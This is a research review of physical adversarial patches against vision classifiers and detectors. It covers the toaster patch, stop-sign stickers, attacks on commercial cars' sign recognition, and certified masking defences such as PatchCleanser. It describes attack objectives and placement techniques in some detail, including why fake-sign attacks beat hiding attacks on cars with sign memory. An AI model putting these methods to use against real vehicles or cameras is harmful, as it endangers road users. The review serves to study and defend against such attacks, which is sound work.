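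Brown and colleagues describe the patch as universal, robust and targeted. "Universal" means that one patch works in any scene, because the training averages over many images. The printed glasses of Sharif and colleagues were not universal, because each pair was made for one wearer's face. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already found universal perturbations, but theirs changed every pixel. "Robust" means that the patch still works when it is moved, turned or resized, because the training also averages over locations and transformations. "Targeted" means that the attacker chooses which wrong answer the classifier gives.

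### How large the patch has to be

The main experiment used five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. In the white-box ensemble attack, Brown and colleagues trained one patch against all five and averaged its success across them. In the single-model attack, they trained and tested on one network. For the black-box test, they trained on four networks and tested on the fifth. They also pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster as a control, since a classifier may reasonably answer "toaster" when the image contains one. They tested each patch size on 400 images, placing the patch at random.

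The real toaster did much worse than the trained patches. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) interpret the published results as showing that a white-box patch must cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. With 400 images, the sampling error on a 90% success rate is only about 3 percentage points either way. A square patch covering 10% of the image is almost a third as wide as the image, so the claim in Brown and colleagues' abstract that the attack works "even when the patches are small" is somewhat overstated.

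A disguised patch has to be even larger to work about as well. Brown and colleagues trained one version to stay close to a tie-dye pattern and cut it into the shape of a peace sign, so that people might take it for a decoration. By Karmon's reading, a disguised patch has to cover about 35% of the image.

How well such patches work on an unfamiliar network became clearer with Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*. They trained ten patches, each covering 5% of the image and aimed at a different class, against three networks at once, and then tested them on networks that had played no part in the training:

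| Network | Used in training? | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Target class reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet | No | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | No | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| Inception v3 | No | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |

On the unfamiliar networks, the patches still caused many errors but seldom produced the answer the attacker wanted. For GoogLeNet and Inception v3, the target reached the top five answers in about a third of the images, so the patches moved predictions toward the target, but usually not far enough to make it the top answer. These patches were half the size that Brown's team needed, and the training networks were old and mostly small, so this isn't a repeat of the 2017 black-box test. It does suggest that an attacker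 who doesn't know the model is more likely to cause an error than to get a chosen answer.

### The banana and the app

In the best-known result from Brown and colleagues, VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers put a printed sticker on the same table, it classified a second photograph as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

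This was a white-box demonstration, because VGG16 was one of the five networks used to train the sticker. Brown and colleagues published the photos and a video but no count of successes and failures with printed patches. They advise keeping the printable version in their appendix within 20 degrees of upright. They also tried the sticker on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app, where it had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They suggest this may be because they had not restricted the patch to colours that a printer can reproduce, whereas Sharif and colleagues had done so for the glasses. The weak result could equally be because they had not trained the patch against the app's model.

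Later papers tend to omit these qualifications. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) says the patch reliably causes errors in both digital and physical settings. Each digital figure is based on hundreds of test images, but the physical evidence is a successful demonstration and a weak result on one app.

### Is the patch the most salient thing in view?

Brown and colleagues argue that because ImageNet counts only one label as correct, even when a photo contains several objects, a network has to learn which object is the most "salient", or prominent. They believe the patch exploits this by being far more salient to the network than any real object.

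Karmon and colleagues tested the idea a month later with smaller patches, which measured 42 by 42 pixels, or 2% of the image, and did not cover the main object. During training they raised the score of the target class and lowered the score of the class that currently scored highest. They made one patch for each of 14 target classes and pasted each patch into the bottom right corner of 100 new images. Inception v3 chose the target class in 74.1% of cases.

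That is a fifth of the area that Brown's team needed, but the task was easier because Karmon and colleagues attacked a single known network and did not rotate, resize or print their patches. Their success rate was also lower. Results varied widely between classes. The "baseball" patch worked on almost everything, while the "volcano" patch rarely worked. Although the patches were trained to work in any scene, 13 of the 14 gave their target an average score of 0.02 or less on images of academic gowns.

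To find out where the wrong answer came from, Karmon and colleagues adjusted all the pixels of each misclassified image in small steps, either towards the correct class or away from the wrong one, and added up the changes. They expected the 42-by-42 square with the most change to lie on the patch if the patch dominated the network's answer. That square overlapped the patch in only about 5% of cases, and the square containing the largest single change overlapped it in below 1%. A square placed at random would overlap the patch roughly 3% of the time. They concluded that the patch is not particularly salient to the network.

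This conclusion is too strong, because the test shows where small changes would most easily alter the answer, which may not be the place that produced it. If the patch has already pushed the score for "baseball" far ahead, changing the patch slightly may do little, and strengthening the whale elsewhere in the picture may do more. The patch must still be the cause of the error, since it is the only thing the attacker added.

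Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap of the image regions that contributed most to a given class, gives nearly the opposite result. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018), Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash put ordinary adversarial patches covering 8% of the image in a corner, and 76% of the heat for the wrong class fell on the patch, which fits Brown's explanation well. They then trained new patches with an added penalty for heat at the patch's location. Only 7% of the heat fell on these patches, slightly less than their share of the area, but they still produced the target class in 78% of images, compared with almost 100% for the ordinary patches. Subramanya and colleagues take this as evidence that Grad-CAM does not reliably locate the cause of a classifier's answer.

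So the salience explanation is partly right. An ordinary patch does outweigh the other objects in view, and at least one standard tool shows this clearly. But a patch can succeed without standing out on that tool, and there is no agreed measure of salience that would settle whether the explanation holds for networks of this type.

Vision transformers divide an image into small squares and compute, for each square, how much information to take from every other one. The weights in this calculation are called attention. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) trained patches to draw as much attention as possible, so that squares all over the image took their information mainly from the patch. Patches covering 0.5% of the image cut the accuracy of some transformers on ImageNet to as low as 0%. The attacker knew the network, placed the patch at a fixed spot and accepted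 any wrong answer, so the task was much easier than making a universal toaster sticker.

Lovisotto and colleagues also found that ordinary patch training makes little use of this weakness. The gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the content of the squares, so a standard attack mostly changes the content. A patch can fool a transformer by monopolising its attention, but usually only if the attacker trains it to do so.

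### Systems that find many objects at once

The salience explanation led Brown and colleagues to expect that an object detector would label the toaster patch as a toaster and still handle the rest of the image normally. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels every box, so it isn't limited to one label per picture.

The second half of the prediction held for Google Brain's own toaster patch. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted the patch into photographs and ran Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on them. The detector still recognised all the other objects. The paper shows this with example images and gives no rate.

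Liu and colleagues then trained a patch against the detector so that the detector would report one object at the patch's position and nothing anywhere else. The usual score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how often its boxes and labels are right. A small patch in the corner lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 75.1 to about 1. But the experiment had a serious flaw and doesn't show that a printed sticker can fool a detector. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, point out that Liu and colleagues never kept the patch's pixel values within the range that an image can hold, so the patch could not be displayed on a screen or printed.

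Lee and Kolter repeated the attack with valid colours on YOLOv3, another popular detector, and compared it with their own method. Their method maximised the detector's ordinary loss, averaged over random positions, sizes, angles and brightness levels. The two columns differ in how confident the detector must be before a box counts.

| Patch, with valid colours | mAP, threshold 0.001 | mAP, threshold 0.5 |
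|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 40.9 |
| DPatch method | 39.6 | 26.8 |
| Lee and Kolter | 13.8 | 7.2 |

With valid colours, the DPatch method did only slightly more damage than a random image of the same size, so much of its effect probably came from adding clutter and covering objects. The new patch did far more damage. Lee and Kolter suggest that the older training goal was too easy to satisfy, because once the detector recognised the patch, there was little left to gain from hiding everything else. Their own goal penalises the patch for every object the detector still finds.

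The prediction therefore holds for a patch trained on classifiers but fails for one trained on detectors. It depended on detectors processing each part of the picture more or less separately, but fast detectors process the whole image in one pass and use an object's surroundings to help detect it. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, exploited this to stop YOLO from detecting one chosen category of object, using patches that touched none of those objects.

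The same holds for image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, as Brown's team had predicted. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019) reports that changes in one region can alter the labels of distant objects in networks that make heavy use of context. An older design that uses less context was barely affected. The more accurate networks were more vulnerable because the context that improves their accuracy also lets an attack on one region affect others.

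Most of these figures come from digital tests, but Lee and Kolter printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam. The patch made YOLOv3 miss objects it did not touch, including moving ones. Its effect weakened with distance. A patch at the side of the picture had to be larger to suppress objects far away, and it failed on those the detector was most confident about.

A patch can fool a model more easily when it covers part of the target. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a 40 cm square cardboard patch for a person to hold in front of the body. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had mostly targeted stop signs, which all look alike, whereas people differ in clothing, size and pose. They therefore trained the patch on many photos of pedestrians, with random changes in angle, size, brightness and noise. They also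 borrowed the penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt colour changes from the work on adversarial glasses.

They tried several training goals against the detector YOLOv2. The most effective was to lower the detector's confidence that any object was present. With the resulting patch digitally pasted onto pedestrians, the detector found 26% of the people it had found before. With a patch of random noise, it found 87%, so about 61 percentage points of the drop came from the pattern and the rest from the obstruction. Lowering only the score for "person" was much less effective, and the detector still found 78%. Patches whose training goal included this score tended to make the detector assign the person to another class, and one of them came to look like a teddy bear.

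Thys and colleagues report that a printed copy worked "quite well" on video as long as the person held it in the right position, but they don't say how often it worked. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

Printed patches can also fail. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), researchers tested a printed patch in photos taken from a drone. They expected it to produce false detections within its own area and to hide a Jeep parked nearby, at least until the drone climbed too high, but it "completely failed our test". Even in a phone photo of the Jeep with several printed patches attached, the detector made no false detections inside the patches.

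## Can a classifier be protected against such stickers?

A patch changes only one region of a picture, so a defence could cancel it by covering that region. But the defender does not know where the patch is, and the attacker may know exactly how the defence searches for it. Some defences look for a suspicious region and remove it, but attackers have broken several of them. Others cover every possible location in turn, which for some images proves that no single patch up to a given size can change the classifier's answer.

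### Why training on small changes is not enough

Adversarial training against small perturbations shows the network only images in which every pixel value stays within ε of the original. Inside a patch, the attacker can set any value to 0 or 255, so the patched image lies far outside the range the network was trained on, even though most of its pixels are unchanged.

Pintor and colleagues tested three networks that other teams had trained to resist small changes to an image. Patches reduced these networks' accuracy from 62.5% to 49.5%, from 64.1% to 48.6% and from 53.5% to 38.5%. Three ordinary networks lost 20 to 28 percentage points under the same patches, so the training may have helped a little. It also limited the patches to producing their target class in at most 0.5% of images. But none of these patches was designed for the network it was tested on.

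The developer could train on patched images instead. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) consider the standard form of this unachievable in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, because a patch can go in so many places and each training step needs new patches. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels fits into an image of 224 by 224 in 37,249 positions. "Unachievable" is too strong, since the same survey describes a method by Rao and colleagues that optimised the patch's location during training without reducing accuracy on clean images. Such training still offers no guarantee against a patch that the developer did not anticipate.

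### A quick test with ready-made patches

Making a strong patch for every new model takes a lot of computation. To avoid this, Pintor and colleagues made ten patches once and pasted each onto the same 5,000 photographs at random positions and angles. Anyone can run a classifier on the resulting 50,000 images, called ImageNet-Patch, and count the errors.

They did this for 127 models. Those trained on much more data than ImageNet generally held up best, and one fell only from 83.8% to 77.4%. Training on artificially varied images gave mixed results. One such network dropped from 76.9% to 63.2%, another from 56.6% to 19.1%.

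A good score does not prove that a model resists patches. The ten patches rarely produced their target class on networks they were not made for, so a model may score well because it differs from the networks used to make them. An attacker who has the model's weights can make a new patch for it, perhaps a larger one or one with a different target. Pintor and colleagues call the test approximate and recommend it only as a first check.

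### Finding the patch and removing it

Two early defences relied on the patch looking unusual. According to Sharma and colleagues, Hayes's digital watermarking method mapped the pixels that most influenced the classifier's answer and painted over dense clusters of them. Naseer and colleagues smoothed regions with irregular changes between neighbouring pixels. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) recount in *PatchCleanser* that Chiang and colleagues then showed both defences failed against an attacker who knew how they worked. Such an attacker can train the patch to evade the defence as well as fool the classifier, much as Subramanya's team trained patches that barely showed up on a Grad-CAM heatmap.

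Two later defences, SentiNet and Jujutsu, tested a suspicious region by moving it, since a universal patch should cause the same wrong answer wherever it is placed. SentiNet sometimes pasted the region over the main object, which could cause an error even if the region was harmless. Jujutsu moved it to a less important part of the picture and, if it found an attack, filled in the original region. Sharma and colleagues report that Jujutsu outperformed the earlier methods and raised few false alarms, though a better attack than those tested could overturn these results.

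### Covering every possible location

PatchCleanser, which Xiang and colleagues developed at Princeton, works with any image classifier and does not need to find the patch first. It uses a set of square masks, arranged so that at least one completely hides the patch wherever it is. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide.

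For a 32-pixel patch and a 224-pixel image, a 3 by 3 set of masks works if each is 96 pixels wide and they start at pixels 0, 65 and 128 in each direction. The masks are numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left. Suppose the picture shows a dog, and an attacker has put a patch at the top edge, across columns 60 to 91. Mask 1 hides the whole patch, mask 2 hides most of it, and the others miss it.

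In the first round, PatchCleanser applies each mask separately and runs the classifier on the nine masked copies. If all nine answers agree, it returns that answer. If they disagree, it notes the majority and begins a second round. For each mask whose answer differs from the majority, it keeps that mask in place and adds each of the nine masks in turn. The answers might look like this:

| First mask | Answer | Answers after adding a second mask | Result |
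|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog | Dog all nine times | Return "dog" |
| 2 | Fox | Dog with mask 1, fox with the others | Discard "fox" |
| 3 to 9 | Cat | Not tested | Majority answer |

If no minority answer passes the second round, PatchCleanser returns the majority answer. Here "dog" passes, although seven of the nine copies gave "cat".

Agreement in the first round does not prove anything by itself. The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. With nine masks, that means checking 45 masked copies. When a mask hides the whole patch, the masked copies of the patched and clean images are identical, so the attacker cannot influence the classifier's answer.

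If the clean image meets this condition, PatchCleanser cannot return a wrong label at any of its three exits:

- All nine first-round answers cannot agree on a wrong label, because at least one mask hides the patch and gives the correct one.
- A wrong minority answer cannot pass the second round, because one of the added masks hides the patch and brings back the correct answer.
- PatchCleanser cannot fall back on a wrong majority. The correct answer would then be in the minority, and the mask that hides the patch would carry it through the second round.

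If the classifier gets even one of the 45 copies wrong, perhaps because two masks together hide the dog's head, the proof fails for that image, even though there may be no patch that fools the defence. Certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the proof holds, is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

### What the proof achieved and what it cost

In its 2021 tests, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network. Its certified accuracy was 62.1% against one square patch placed anywhere in the image and covering 2% of the pixels. The best earlier certified defence had reached 26.0%, with 54.6% clean accuracy. Most earlier methods used networks whose internal features each depend on a small region of the image, which limits what a patch can corrupt but also makes the network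 less accurate.

The protection weakens as the patch grows:

| Patch, share of the image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 59.0% |
| 8% | 46.1% |
| 25% | 20.5% |

These results use a 6 by 6 set of masks. With more masks, each can be smaller, so the classifier sees more of the picture. For a 2% patch, each mask hides 18% of the picture in the 3 by 3 set but only 8% in the 6 by 6 set. However, more masks take more computing time. Xiang and colleagues measured about 672 milliseconds per image for the accurate version, against 12 to 44 milliseconds for the fastest earlier defences. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%.

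### One square patch of a known size

The proof holds only for the number, shape and size of patches that the defender planned for. Xiang and colleagues tested other cases on 500 ImageNet images. Certified accuracy was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% when the attacker could use any rectangle of that area. It was 45.8% against two 1% squares and 63.2% against one 2% square.

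The defender also has to estimate the patch's size in advance. Too high an estimate lowers certified accuracy, and the guarantee no longer holds if the patch is larger than estimated. A physical sticker's size is hard to estimate because it fills more of the picture as the camera gets closer. Against a patch as large as the original toaster sticker, about 10% of the image, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy would be between 21% and 46%.

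### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a much higher certified accuracy of 75.5% for a 2% patch on ImageNet, with 84.5% clean accuracy. They use a single round of overlapping masks, placed so that any possible patch is hidden by six of them. If the classifier's answers on the masked images disagree, CertMask returns a class that appears exactly six times. If no class does, it returns the majority answer.

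This figure is doubtful as a guarantee. The paper's four theorems deal with how many masks are needed to cover the patch, and none proves that the vote returns the correct label. The voting rule also appears to have a loophole. If an attacker fools all but one of the copies in which the patch is still visible, the correct class gets seven votes instead of six, and the wrong majority wins. It also isn't clear that the method saves computation. By the paper's formula, this setting needs 1,176 masked copies, while a full PatchCleanser check with 36 masks needs 666. A more reliable figure is the 64.9% that Lyu and colleagues cite for MSGreedyCutout, a 2023 method that improves the training of PatchCleanser's classifier and has a clean accuracy of 82.4%.

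Other recent work offers weaker guarantees. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that its detector can certify almost all correctly classified images when patches cover 2% of an ImageNet image. But a detector only raises an alarm, and an attacker can set it off repeatedly, which is a serious problem for a driverless car with nobody to take over. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) extends certification to a classifier's top k answers. Its method still certified 29.9% to 57.3% of images across three datasets with patches 96 pixels wide.

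PatchCleanser is also limited in use because its certificates come from clean test images with known labels, while a working system receives unlabelled images that may already contain a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that the usual check can never certify an image whose patch is fooling the classifier. The classifier gives one answer when the patch is hidden and another when the image is unmasked, so the required agreement is impossible. MRCert instead looks for one mask after which the answer stays the same whatever three further masks hide.

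Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images and compared MRCert with PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser:

| Patch width | Measure | Undefended | PatchCURE | MRCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | Correct | 14.6% | 67.6% | 62.4% |
| 16 pixels | Correct and certified | – | 12.8% | 44.2% |
| 32 pixels | Correct | 0.0% | 62.2% | 49.0% |
| 32 pixels | Correct and certified | – | 0.0% | 24.8% |

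PatchCURE recovered the correct label more often, but a user could not tell which of its answers on successfully attacked images came with a guarantee. MRCert provides that information, but its certified accuracy on clean images against a 32-pixel patch was 39.5%, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE. MRCert's proof also assumes that every incoming image is either clean or contains only one patch. Certifying the full ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card.

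Masking works poorly when a small detail determines the class. For example, a mask over the centre can hide the digits that distinguish a 30 sign from an 80 sign. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) used PatchCleanser with two normally trained traffic-sign classifiers and could certify only 1.7% and 4.8% of images. With the weaker classifier, they could not certify any of the 651 speed-limit images.

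Training the classifiers on images covered by pairs of the defence's masks raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%. The baseline omitted the training with blanked-out squares that Xiang and colleagues used by default, so the improvement over PatchCleanser as published may be smaller. Saxena and colleagues also tested actual digital patches. The better of the normally trained classifiers scored 76.6% without a defence but 74.6% with PatchCleanser, because the masks caused errors. After the new training, the defended classifier reached 85.7%. These patches targeted the undefended classifier, so an attacker who took the masks into account might do better.

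## Do printed attacks work on road signs, cars and robots?

Stickers on a stop sign can make a road-sign classifier misclassify it as a speed limit sign, but complete driving systems have usually recognised the sign anyway. Patches have been much more effective against a newer kind of robot that turns camera images directly into movements. Researchers staged all of these attacks, so the results show what a printed pattern can do in a test but not how often anyone has tried one on the road.

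### The argument of July 2017

In Kurakin's experiment, the phone camera pointed straight at the page, whereas a car sees a sign grow larger as it approaches. Lu, Sibai and two colleagues at the University of Illinois thought this difference would defeat most attacks. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), they made adversarial stop signs with three standard methods, printed them on A4 paper, photographed them from two distances and ran the YOLO detector on the photos.

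The effect of BIM depended heavily on distance. At 0.5 metres, the detector found 29% of the attacked signs and 65% of the clean ones. At 1.5 metres, it found 27% and 28%, so the attack had almost no effect, but the detector was already missing most clean signs at that distance, which left few detections for the attack to prevent. Not every pattern weakened with distance. When the fast method was used against a classifier, the recognition rate for attacked signs was 47% at 0.5 metres, compared with 67% for clean signs, and 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 30%.

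Lu and colleagues also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times, running the detector on two frames per second. The detector mistook one attacked sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. They concluded that a car could take a majority vote over many frames. A majority vote works only if no pattern can fool the detector from most distances, and they had tested only patterns computed for a single view.

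OpenAI replied the following week in *Robust adversarial inputs*. Athalye (2017) agreed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. He had altered a photo of a cat so that a classifier labelled it a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the label "tabby cat". He then computed the perturbation over many random sizes at once, an early form of Expectation over Transformation, and the new image fooled the classifier at every size he targeted. This disproved the general claim that a change of distance defeats adversarial images, but it did not show that a sign could fool a car, because he tested digital images on a classifier.

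### Stickers that turn "stop" into a speed limit

Later that month, researchers at four American universities and Samsung posted a test on real signs. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, looked for the perturbation δ that minimises

λ·‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), target) ]

M is a mask that confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, and λ sets the penalty on the size of the change. NPS, taken from the work on adversarial glasses, is the penalty for unprintable colours. The last term is the loss for the target class, averaged over photos xᵢ of a real sign, taken from various distances and angles and in different light, and artificially altered copies. Tᵢ tilts and resizes the stickers to match the sign in each photo.

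To decide where to put the stickers, they first let the perturbation cover the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated it in a few small areas. They then placed the mask over those areas and shaped it to look like graffiti, which most drivers ignore.

The team attacked two classifiers. One recognised 17 types of American road sign and used a network design from the CleverHans library. The other was trained on German signs, with American stop signs replacing the German ones. In the laboratory, the team photographed the sign from 15 positions, at various angles and between 5 and 40 feet away. Black and white stickers made the first classifier report "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 positions and the second report "Speed Limit 80" in 12. A design that spelled out "LOVE" and "HATE" fooled the first classifier in 10 positions, and the five where it failed were all 10 feet away or closer.

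For the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a phone in a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign and drove past it at up to 20 mph. They classified every tenth frame. The stickers produced the target class, a speed limit sign, in 84.8% of frames on the first classifier and 87.5% on the second. A poster covering the whole sign produced it in every frame on the first classifier. A majority vote over these frames would therefore also have returned the speed limit. Each figure comes from two drives on a straight road, so the percentages are imprecise, but the effect is large.

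A car couldn't have obtained these frames in this form, however, because Eykholt and colleagues cropped every picture to the sign by hand. When the crop was partly random but still contained most of the sign, the stickers made the first classifier output the target class in 70% of pictures and the second in 60%. Counting any wrong answer, the rates were 90% and 100%.

### Finding the sign before reading it

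In October, the Illinois group ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker team's photos and videos. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) report in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that both detectors found the altered signs about as well as clean ones.

They gave several reasons why a detector should be harder to fool than a classifier. The classifiers were given pictures cropped tightly to the sign and resized, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. These pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker had few pixels to change. A detector's boxes rarely fit the sign exactly, so the pattern appears in a slightly different place each time. The detector can also use the sign's surroundings as evidence.

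Lu and colleagues also argued that one pattern can work across a range of distances and angles only if the network's errors match the way a picture changes as the camera moves. They saw no good reason why the errors would match in this way, and thought it more likely that the cropping had removed the variation.

The comparison with detectors was less decisive than it looked because the sticker team had computed its patterns to fool two classifiers. Running detectors on the same pictures tested whether those patterns would also fool other models, which such patterns often fail to do. It could not show how well a pattern made for a detector would work.

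Three of the four Illinois researchers answered that question themselves in December, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They made three patterns by lowering Faster R-CNN's stop-sign score, averaged over frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching a sign. All three fooled the detector when pasted digitally into new videos. When printed, only the most extreme pattern worked in a drive-by test, and the researchers suspected that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign had helped.

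In the same month, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) reported that the sticker team had fooled YOLO. The full results followed in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). YOLO v2 divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes in each. The attack finds the box with the highest probability of containing a stop sign and lowers that probability, until none of the 1,805 boxes passes the detector's threshold. The team also varied the sign's size, position and perspective during the calculation. The table shows how often the detector missed the sign in video frames:

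| Attack | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers | YOLO v2 | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Poster made for YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

The patterns the Illinois group had doubted do exist, although they are easy to see and weaken outdoors. Eykholt and colleagues tested them at distances of up to 30 feet (about 9 metres) and left open the question of moving vehicles. The distance matters because a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake.

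### Why hiding a sign in most frames is not enough

In a driving system, a tracker links detections from successive frames, so an object does not vanish if the detector misses it in one frame. A planner then decides where the car should stop, and a controller operates the brakes. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking makes attacks harder, although carefully made adversarial examples can still succeed.

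Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether the best published attacks would make a complete self-driving system run a stop sign. They printed full-size signs, stood them at the roadside and filmed them along the direction of driving at distances from 45 metres down to 4, then recorded how often each detector found the sign in each distance range. They fed these rates into a driving simulator. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames in one range, the simulator randomly deleted 60% of the detections in that range. The simulated car used a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a controller from the open-source OpenPilot system.

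They tested five pairings of an attack and a detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The car never ran the stop sign, because it always began tracking the sign before it had to brake. One attack on YOLOv3, for instance, had a success rate of 53.1% over the whole approach, but the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before the braking point at 30 mph.

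The success rates of the detector attacks were misleading. The highest, 71.2%, came from Eykholt's method against YOLO v2 and is an average over nine distance ranges. YOLO v2 detected no signs beyond 20 metres, even clean ones. Its miss rate on clean signs, averaged the same way, was 66.4%, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

The simulation may underestimate some attacks, because it deletes detections independently. Real misses can come in long runs, for example while the sun shines on the sign at a certain angle, and a long run would make a tracker lose the sign. Wang and colleagues also beat the system in simulation by redesigning the attacks to concentrate on the distances that matter for braking. They report that violations rose by around 70%, which presumably means percentage points, since the earlier attacks had caused none.

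### Four cars on the market

Commercial systems are harder to study because their makers do not publish the models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one car's sign recognition in real driving conditions, but a result from one car does not show how common the weakness is.

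Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test so far, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four of these five recent cars: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They reported their findings to the manufacturers and agreed with them not to reveal which four they tested.

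The researchers tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs with three published attacks: Eykholt's, one by Zhao and colleagues (2019), and one by Jia and colleagues (2022). None of the three teams had released its code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks. The rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on detectors like those in the original papers. The researchers computed each attack on two publicly available detectors and hoped it would transfer to the car. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car did not show the sign to the driver when it should have.

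| Car | Signs it recognises | Keeps a sign in memory after it disappears | Attack combinations | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 6 | 0 |
| C2 | Stop and speed limit | Yes | 12 | 2 |
| C3 | Speed limit | Yes | 6 | 0 |
| C4 | Speed limit | Yes | 6 | 0 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked, or 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. One used Eykholt's method and the other used Zhao's, and both hid the stop sign from car C2 in all three runs. Jia's attack failed in every combination, although the original paper had reported success against an unnamed commercial car.

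Each combination was tested only three times. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 failures may be attacks that sometimes work. The overall finding that most academic attacks did not carry over to these cars is more reliable.

#### What the cars remember

Wang and colleagues think a feature they call spatial memorization is part of the explanation. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking drops a lost object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

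An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must therefore succeed at every moment of the approach, because one clear view is enough to store it. An attacker who wants the car to report a fake sign has to succeed only once. If the approach consists of m periods, each long enough to store a sign, and fᵢ is the attack's success rate in period i, then

chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

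chance of showing a fake sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_m)

With five periods and a success rate of 50% in each, the chance of hiding a sign is 3%, while the chance of showing a fake one is 97%. The researchers applied these formulas to outdoor measurements of printed stop signs on academic detectors:

| Hiding attack | White-box, average over frames | White-box, with memory | Transfer, average over frames | Transfer, with memory |
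|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack can fail overall if it works poorly over one range of distances. The white-box version of Eykholt's attack worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but between 5 and 10 metres it hid the sign in only 10% of frames. The fake signs made with Zhao's method did much better, with 87.6% in the white-box test and 64.2% on unfamiliar detectors. The tests on the four cars covered only hiding, so they may overstate the cars' security against fake signs.

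The formulas assume that success in one period is independent of success in the next. If an attack that works at 20 metres is also likely to work at 15, the true chance of hiding the sign is higher than the product.

Memory fits the general drop in success rates well, but it doesn't explain the differences between the cars. No attack worked on C1, the only car without memory, while the one car that attacks did fool has it. Transfer to an unknown model probably accounts for many of the failures by itself, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't inspect these systems to check.

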